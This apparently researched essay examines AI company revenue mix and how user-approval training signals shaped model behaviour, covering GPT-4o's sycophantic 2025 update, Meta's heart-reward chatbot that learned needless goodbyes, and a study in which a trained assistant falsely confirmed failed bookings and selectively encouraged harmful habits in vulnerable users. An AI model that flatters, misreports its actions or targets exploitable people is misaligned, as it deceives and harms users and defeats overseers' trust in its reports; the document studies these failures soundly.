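Anthropic tells investors that developers and other professionals tend to take up Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. It warns that a rival with a stronger consumer product could win them away. Their recommendations are therefore worth much more to Anthropic than their $20 monthly subscriptions. But many of them are programmers, who can test what they recommend.

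### OpenAI's shift toward business

At the start of 2026, about 60% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had expected the two shares to be equal by the end of the year. In August she told shareholders that business revenue was already larger, according to a person at the meeting cited in TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

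A good part of the shift happened in July, when OpenAI's total revenue rose 20% over June and its business revenue rose 32%. If business and consumer revenue were equal in July, business supplied about 45% of the total in June, and consumer revenue still grew by about 10% in July.

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which reported the news first, attributed the increase to demand for newer models and business products.

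On September 29, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The two figures cover the same months and differ because they count sales through partners differently, not because OpenAI lost customers.

If a company buys $100 of AI service through a cloud provider that keeps $20 (an invented cut), Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's $20 as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which here would be $80. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The choice of method matters a lot for Anthropic, which made about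 48% of its first-half sales through cloud providers.

The method of counting revenue also affects the customer mix, because customers who buy AI through a cloud provider are mostly businesses. If OpenAI's $50 billion splits evenly between businesses and consumers, and the extra $20 billion counted under Anthropic's method all comes from businesses, then businesses account for $45 billion of $70 billion, or 64%.

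The $50 billion fits the quarterly result quite well. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) cites an August Financial Times report that OpenAI's annual revenue pace had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to just over $40 billion, so it must have started near $30 billion. A steady climb from $30 billion to $50 billion averages $40 billion a year, or $10 billion for the quarter. OpenAI has also said that its revenue pace from business customers doubled over those three months. If business customers began at 45% of the $30 billion, doubling would take them to about $27 billion, or 54% of the total by the end of September, a much narrower majority than Anthropic's.

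### Where advertisers pay

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI hopes to earn money from them through advertising. It began testing ads in February 2026 and runs them on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. By August, annualized ad revenue was approaching $1 billion. Friar said at an industry event that it reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30 (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The $3 billion figure is a poor guide to a normal month because it scales up a shopping peak to a full year. Even $2 billion is about 4% of OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue. But ad revenue doubled between August and the holidays, while the rest of the business barely grew for most of the autumn.

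Advertising is hard to classify by whether customers can check results, because the advertisers who pay and the people who use the assistant are different groups. Advertisers can count sales, which are a fairly good measure of whether the ads worked, while someone who asked ChatGPT which running shoes to buy has only an impression of the answer.

Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, which brought in more than $200 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms*. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write above search results, appear in nearly half of all searches, and ads appear in about a quarter of the results in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google also sells AI subscriptions at $19.99 and $249.99 a month. Stefano Pontoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, said in an interview that Google now makes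 money from its AI mainly through AI Overviews. It is hard to estimate how much of the $200 billion comes from them, because the same searches would have brought in much of it anyway.

Meta also earns nearly all of its money from advertising, and its assistant is built into the social apps that carry the ads. xAI's Grok is closely tied to the social network X, which sells both ads and subscriptions. Good figures for what either assistant earns are hard to find. But the argument that paying business customers will demand models that work applies only weakly to a company like Meta, whose customers are mostly buying people's attention.

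### How much of the money pays for checkable work

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter. About 69% of that would be business or metered revenue if Anthropic's usage-based share stayed at its first-half level of 80% and half of OpenAI's revenue came from business. Sacra's figures put Anthropic's usage-based revenue at $26.3 billion from January to September, which leaves about $13.2 billion for the third quarter, or 78% of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. Using 78% instead of 80% lowers the combined share to 68%.

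| Assumption for the third quarter | Business or metered revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 80% metered, OpenAI 50% business | $18.6 billion | $27.0 billion | 69% |
| Anthropic 78%, OpenAI 50% | $18.2 billion | $27.0 billion | 68% |
| Anthropic 78%, OpenAI 40% | $17.2 billion | $27.0 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic 78%, OpenAI's partner sales counted in full | $22.2 billion | $31.0 billion | 72% |

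The last row raises OpenAI's quarterly revenue from $10 billion to $14 billion, the same proportion as $50 billion to $70 billion, and counts the extra $4 billion as business revenue. None of these changes affects the answer much, but including Google would affect it more. If a tenth of Google's advertising revenue counted as AI revenue, again an invented share, it would add about $5 billion a quarter and lower the 68% to 57%.

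The more serious problem is that the 69% includes revenue from uses that may have no objective check. It is the sum of Anthropic's metered revenue from all customers and OpenAI's business revenue, metered or not. Some metered customers are individuals, and others are companies that build products for the public. The bill for a tutoring app, for example, grows with use whether or not the pupils learn anything. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) gives examples of what companies build on Claude, including a retailer's customer service bot and an advertising firm's campaign assistant. The retailer at least has resolution counts, though these have the weaknesses that Intercom's pricing showed. Employees who use an assistant at work don't always get a result that can be clearly checked either. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to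 more than 470,000 people, and a good part of what consultants produce is writing and advice.

Coding is the largest kind of work with cheap outcome checks, so its share of revenue would help. The best figure for 2026 comes from February, when Anthropic put Claude Code at more than $2.5 billion annualized. The company's total pace was then $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so Claude Code supplied about 18%. (PYMNTS mentions the $2.5 billion close to a company-wide figure of $30 billion. Dividing one by the other gives about 8%, which is wrong, because the $30 billion dates from April.)

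The 18% leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' coding tools, which pay Anthropic by the request, so it is a lower bound on coding's share in February. The figure is also dated, since Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, more than five times the February level. The spending gap between people with and without Claude Code suggests that coding revenue has grown at least as fast.

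Business contracts supplied only half of Claude Code's revenue in early 2026, and the rest presumably came from individuals and small teams. The 69% figure therefore leaves out some checkable coding work. It also includes a lot of work that isn't checkable.

Business and metered revenue makes up 68% of the two companies' income. For checkable work to supply half of the total, it would have to account for 74% of that business and metered revenue if none of the remaining revenue were checkable. If a fifth of the remaining revenue came from coding or something equally easy to test, the requirement would fall to about 64%. Both figures seem high for a customer base that includes so many office workers. The checkable share of all revenue seems more likely to be between a quarter and a half, but that is a guess, and a later figure for coding could change it considerably.

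### Users and revenue point in different directions

The companies rank quite differently by number of users. Sacra reports more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT as of August 2026, and more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app. EMARKETER expected 30% of US internet users to use ChatGPT each week in 2026, 21.8% to use Gemini and 5.4% to use Claude. Yet Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, though some of the gap is due to the difference in accounting.

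If Claude had about the same share of users in other countries as in the US, Anthropic would earn roughly nine times as much per weekly user as OpenAI. Pontoni estimates that Anthropic's revenue per user is about 40 times Gemini's. These averages describe few users, because they combine people who chat for free with programmers whose employers pay thousands of dollars a year.

OpenAI has the widest gap of any one company between the people who use its products and the customers who bring in its revenue. PYMNTS reports about 15 million paying subscribers in mid-2025 and more than 9 million paying business users by February 2026, compared with 900 million weekly users in total. These figures are from different dates, but only a few percent of users can have been paying. Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year comes to about $2 per weekly user, while Anthropic's average large customer pays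 about a million times as much.

Judging by these numbers, approval signals and revenue seem to come largely from different people. Free users can supply billions of ratings and return visits while contributing almost nothing to current income. They still have some value because they might later subscribe or bring an assistant to work. OpenAI also has to justify its valuation with growth, and a billion people who don't yet pay are an obvious source of it. So their small share of revenue doesn't mean OpenAI will ignore what they like.

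### How quickly spending follows the models

If business customers discipline AI companies by moving their money, spending should change when models get better or worse. Some evidence from the summer of 2026 supports this. After a sluggish start to the year, OpenAI's revenue rose 20% in July, the month it released GPT-5.6. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a run of Anthropic models that people disliked and the strength of OpenAI's Astra model, though he also mentions a possible seasonal lull.

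Growth slowed partly because growing by 144% gets harder as a company gets larger. But revenue also grew by less in dollars, by $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion. Price cuts explain only part of that. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

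Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. A company with this shortage can miss out on growth even if its model is excellent, because it can't meet the extra demand.

OpenAI's good July is just as hard to attribute to quality alone, because the company was cutting prices at the same time. Friar told shareholders that business customers had moved from running up large AI bills to watching "cost per unit of intelligence." In the week ending August 18, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that volume doesn't measure spending, and a cheap model can get more traffic than a better one.

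Buyers seem able to switch. Sacra reports that companies often use both suppliers and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. This seems to conflict with Amodei's remark that switching is harder than it looks, but they can both be true if customers readily move new work and leave old systems alone. Customers also move for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, the legal software company Spellbook shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

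The autumn is a weaker example than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays the report's view that GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, blames the model for most of the trouble. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so it can't have held back sales in October, and customers had it for only about two weeks of the two months.

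GPT-6.2 could still explain why OpenAI missed its target. A pace 20% below plan implies a plan of about $62.5 billion, and OpenAI may well have expected a new model to lift sales as GPT-5.6 had. If so, something else stopped the growth, and GPT-6.2 did not restart it. Insiders told the Journal that customers had not increased their spending, which fits Friar's account of buyers watching their costs. OpenAI's price cuts may also have lowered revenue until usage caught up. By late October, Anthropic also had a better product, Opus 5.5, which it says costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Forlini also names new models from Google and Amazon, but Google's came out in late November and Amazon's in December, too late to explain what happened in October.

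The word "stagnating" could also mislead. At a flat pace of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would earn $12.5 billion in a full quarter, 25% more than it earned in the third. The pace is also partly a projection, because Landymore explains that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a forecast of a year's usage based on recent data. If September was unusually busy, the forecast was too high then, and the comparison could understate growth since.

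One early tester of GPT-6.2 wrote that he "genuinely hated" certain aspects of it and preferred Opus 5.5 for coding, although he thought its ability to operate a computer was remarkable. Programmers can run tests on a new model's work, but they also use the model all day, and their advice to employers on what to buy partly reflects whether they liked it.

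## What happens when user approval is the training signal

Free ChatGPT users bring in little revenue, but their ratings can still change the model if OpenAI trains on them. The best-documented case of this is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025.

### How the April 2025 update got out

A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the company builds an update. Engineers fine-tune the model on example answers, then run reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. For the April update, the engineers had several candidate changes, including better use of user feedback,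 memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Employees later told the New York Times how OpenAI chose the version it released. Engineers made many versions, kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and then ran an A/B test (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Users preferred the answers from the winner, known internally as HH, and those who had it were more likely to come back each day.

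OpenAI also has a team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone and tries each version by hand. Its members thought HH was off, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers found the model slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The difference matters because managers can overrule a complaint about style more easily than a warning about something the company had told its models to avoid. In either case, OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because users who had tried it liked it.

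The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

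### Why the new signal tipped the balance

OpenAI put only part of the blame on the thumbs data. It concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check," and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It didn't explain what the primary signal was.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the thumbs data gets a share *w* of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.3*w*, or 0.2 − 0.5*w*. The lead disappears when *w* reaches 0.4. At *w* = 0.2 the candid answer is still ahead by 0.1, so engineers who tested this change alone would see nothing wrong. Now suppose another change, perhaps to memory, reduces the lead by 0.15. By itself, it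 would also leave the candid answer ahead, by 0.05. Together, the two changes put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this. OpenAI compares versions by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded HH for earning a thumbs-up, so the test largely measured whether the training had worked. OpenAI needed a measurement that didn't depend on users liking the answer, such as a set of bad business plans that the model ought to criticize. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

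The diagnosis also makes the problem look newer than it was. In the Wall Street Journal, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that an internal shift toward user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A longer text of the article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), reported that ChatGPT was showing people two answers and asking which they preferred, millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization," and some had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. If this is right, the thumbs reward was a new approval signal added to an older and probably larger one.

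OpenAI's next step fits that account. It went back to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. Outcomes are easiest to check in these subjects. The checks identified a real improvement, and that improvement became a reason to keep a model that flattered people.

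### Warmth, growth and the end of GPT-4o

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how much the chatbot contributed, and OpenAI is among those who say the question is open. In earlier research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove harm either, but the finding counts against using return visits as a measure of benefit.

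GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists who tested it with the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. But many users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, and within days Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

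In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by year's end. Altman announced the same month that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users can now pick a personality, such as candid, quirky or friendly.

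When Altman declared the "code red" in early December, he paused other projects, which Fortune (2025) reported included OpenAI's advertising plans. His memo asked for "better use of user signals," which Schechner and colleagues took to mean more training on data such as one-click feedback. They wrote that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now get its benefits, chiefly a large increase in daily users. In the text that Low reposted, one person who had worked on the model called the earlier increase a "wow" bump.

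"User signals" could mean thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers or whether people return the next day, and "better use" need not mean a larger weight. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety systems. In the invented example above, the result depends on whether *w* is above or below 0.4, and OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent for its own training. Still, the memo makes it unlikely that OpenAI wanted user feedback to count for less.

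In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably higher, since the Times had already reported hundreds of millions of daily users. The 0.1% also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because only paying customers had that option after August 2025.

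Some users begged Altman to keep GPT-4o, and others tried to rebuild it on their own computers. OpenAI retired it anyway, so the company doesn't give in to every group of devoted users. But it said it had taken people's fondness for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" into account in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Offering warmth as a setting, rather than training it into everybody's model, lets users who want a blunt assistant have one. But the people most at risk from a flattering companion may be the most likely to choose the friendly setting.

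### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reward based on thumbs ratings contributed. Meta's experiment with heart emojis comes closer to isolating the effect of rewarding user approval. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

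| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 replies, but the average helpfulness score, which comes from a model trained on expert raters' judgments, fell by 16%. The smaller weight looks like a better tradeoff, and Han and colleagues call it a healthy balance. The evidence that it increased hearts at all is thin, though, and much weaker than the evidence for the 28% increase. Their 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomly assigned users, who may each send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

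The model's goodbyes were a shortcut to approval. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in Meta's data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to end conversations. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. Rewarding approval probably worked against engagement here, even though the two are often treated as the same thing. That would be a bad result for a company that wanted people to spend more time in its app.

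The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for correctly refusing requests. Filtering the data barely helped with the refusals, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the penalty. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users have the least to check. Han and colleagues mainly noticed a more cheerful tone. They didn't measure sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot also became more likely to agree with people who were wrong.

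Meta also found a way to use approval data without training the chatbot on it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the prediction to block releases that would please users less. A company that did this would still be selecting for approval, but more slowly, by choosing among finished models.

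### When only a few users reward bad answers

Averages over a million prompts can hide what happens to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users because experimenting on real ones would have been unethical and expensive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other AI models to play the users and rate the conversations. Each round of training pushed the model toward the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

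One of the four situations involved a booking tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant began reporting that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another situation, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and the assistant learned to give it. In the third, it nudged undecided people toward risky choices, and in the fourth, it agreed with extreme political opinions.

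Real people who discuss a drug habit often want honest advice, so the experimenters ran a second version in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. It identified the 2% from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the result held when those details changed.

The other 98% protect the 2% if the model has to treat everyone alike, but not if it can tell the groups apart. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful answer raises approval by 0.5 among the 2% and lowers it by 0.5 among everyone else. Giving that answer to everyone changes average approval by 0.01 − 0.49, a loss of 0.48. If the model gives it only to the 2%, average approval rises by 0.01, because the people who would disapprove never see it. An A/B test would show a small improvement.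 Memory and personalization make it easier to tell users apart. In his December memo, Altman asked for more personalization as well as better use of user signals.

The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking case, it stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Public tests for sycophancy often showed no change from the original model, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were exploitable.

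Williams and colleagues designed their users to be exploitable, and they call one of the four situations unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can find such people if they exist, but not how many exist or whether ChatGPT ever learned to target them. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is nearly 30 times smaller than the experiment's 2%, and training might not pick up a pattern so rare. But mental health professionals told the Times that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. If all 560,000 had stopped using ChatGPT, the number of weekly users would have fallen by about 0.07%, too little to notice when tracking a growth target of 5%.

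### How people respond to flattery

Experiments with simulated users do not show how ordinary people react when an assistant takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Science, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized that person's actions. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

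In the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot didn't. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

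Yet people rated the flattering replies higher and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. They often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits would both have favored it, so combining the two would not have kept a company from rewarding flattery.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The gap in ratings could therefore come partly from dislike of criticism, not just pleasure in flattery. In the live conversations nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who declined to apologize may have been right. Participants only stated whether they would return, and they did so right after a single session. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. That may well be true, but finding out whether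 people eventually tire of an adviser who always agrees would take months of data on real users.

The same researchers tested 11 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases. This tendency is not limited to models from companies that depend on consumers.

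### Hired raters and public votes

Hired raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The study by Wen and colleagues was the main evidence that such tricks arise in ordinary RLHF. In one version, they trained a model against a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Evaluators accepted 47% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 70% after it.

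Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reran this version for ICLR Blogposts and found that, besides the passages being truncated, the reward model hadn't seen them at all, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded. In their rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time and made up evidence to support it. The 70% is therefore a poor guide to normal RLHF. It may be a better guide to what happens when neither the model nor the judge can look up the answer, roughly as when a chatbot and a user discuss whether a new café will succeed. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models improved at the task and misled evaluators far less often.

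LMArena turns its votes into a public ranking, and companies care about their position. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals did little better on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. But according to the Journal's sources in the text that Low reposted, people loved the version that OpenAI entered on the site anonymously. GPT-4o went on to reach the top with record scores. Votes don't record people's reasons. The voters may have noticed real qualities that science tests miss, such as clear writing, or they may have enjoyed the flattery.

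A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 showed that a company might enter a special version of its model to win these votes. The version that reached second place was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one developers could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Other companies still wanted to rank highly. In his December memo, Altman gave a top ranking as his example of what better use of user signals should achieve, writing that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena," as Tangermann quotes it in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

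### Which failures users punish

Consumers forced OpenAI to act in April 2025, faster than most business customers could have renegotiated a contract. This suggests that user satisfaction can correct a model, but it may not do so reliably, since users had preferred the same model in the A/B test a short time before.

Part of the answer is that users in an A/B test see only their own conversations, so someone who hears that their idea is brilliant can't tell that the model praises everybody's. Public complaints let people compare the responses they got. The person who asked about the soggy cereal café also knew the right answer in advance and could check the model's response against it. Somebody with a serious plan for a café couldn't do that and would have found the same encouragement pleasant.

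The two groups may also have disagreed. Furious users are more likely to post than mildly pleased ones, but an A/B test counts them equally. The posts favored critics of flattery in April and people who missed GPT-4o in August, and OpenAI gave in both times. User complaints can therefore push a company toward or away from candor, depending on which users are angriest.

The table shows how users responded to five kinds of behavior and when they could have discovered a problem. The last column is a judgment.

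| Behavior | How users responded | When they could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Gushing praise (GPT-4o, April 2025) | Preferred it in the A/B test; vocal users objected after release | At once, if they asked about a plainly bad idea |
| Cooler replies (GPT-5, August 2025) | Protested until OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers | At once |
| Needless goodbyes (Meta's chatbot) | Gave more hearts overall | At once |
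| False booking confirmations (simulated users) | Gave good ratings | On the day of travel |
| Taking the user's side in a quarrel | Rated it higher and were more inclined to return | Months later, or never |

Users seem to punish faults of manner, which they can notice in the first few replies, more readily than faults of substance. The goodbyes are an exception, probably because the feedback button was a heart. An annoyed user can only withhold a heart, and since hardly any replies get one, withholding it gives little information. A thumbs-down carries more information, and OpenAI is right that it usually means something went wrong, but users can press it only for failures they notice.

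Given time, the market might well work for the false bookings. Anyone who arrives at an airport without a ticket will stop trusting the assistant, and a company that waited a month before counting the rating would learn about the lie. The quarrel is harder because a friend who never receives an apology may drift away, and the user may blame the friend. Waiting longer for the rating wouldn't help much.

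Users can also leave, and competition for them was intense in late 2025. Google's Gemini app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of the app store after Google released a popular image generator. OpenAI responded to this kind of pressure with the growth goal in October and the memo in December. At least in this case, the threat of losing users made the company want more approval data in training.

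A company could give people the warmth they want without flattering them. One of the experiments in Science, with 804 people, varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. A warm, humanlike style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make up, whereas taking their side had a large effect. Training for warmth may still make a model somewhat less accurate. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the kindness, the agreement or both, so a company needs its own tests of whether the model disagrees when it should. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add such tests.

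## How evidence from paid work reaches training

A bank that uses Claude on its own software can see which tests pass and which services fail, but under the standard contracts most of that evidence stays with the bank. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on individuals' conversations unless the person opts out, but they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. If the results of paid work shape the models, the effect must be mostly indirect.

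### Whose data the companies may use

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it, unless you opt out." Sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so paying $20 a month doesn't turn it off (OpenAI, *What if I want to keep my history on*). Anthropic used to train on a conversation only if the user had opted in, but it reversed that default in August 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, and new users do pick a setting when they sign up.

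| Company | May train on, unless the user objects | Doesn't train on, unless the customer agrees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare; the API |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those accounts | Claude for Work, Government and Education; the API, including through Amazon and Google |

Most of Anthropic's revenue is usage-based, and most of that presumably comes from customers in the right-hand column, who by default supply the least training data.

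But consumer accounts also include plenty of work with good checks. A programmer who uses Claude Code on a personal Max plan counts as a consumer, and the session log will often contain test results and error messages. Business contracts supplied only half of Claude Code's revenue in early 2026, so Anthropic may have a large stock of checkable work to train on without using data from business accounts. The terms don't specify what Anthropic does with those logs. It could turn the test results into rewards, use the sessions as examples to imitate, or just study what people ask for.

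User ratings can reach training more easily than other evidence. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*, an outside record of Anthropic's terms, notes that the company may train on any conversation a user has rated, even if that user has opted out. If a programmer has opted out, Anthropic can't train on a failed test from one of their sessions unless they rate that session, even with a thumbs-up.

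Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. The longer period covers resumed chats, so a café owner who returned to a chat after a bad year to complain about the advice would add the outcome to the original conversation, though probably very few people do this.

Business customers have recently pushed for the labs to see even less. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days, even for organizations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the purpose as trust and safety, not training. Some companies still limited which models their staff could use because they feared for their intellectual property, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage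 over privacy concerns*, which relays a report by The Information. Mowshowitz mentions the retention issue among the problems behind Anthropic's weak third quarter.

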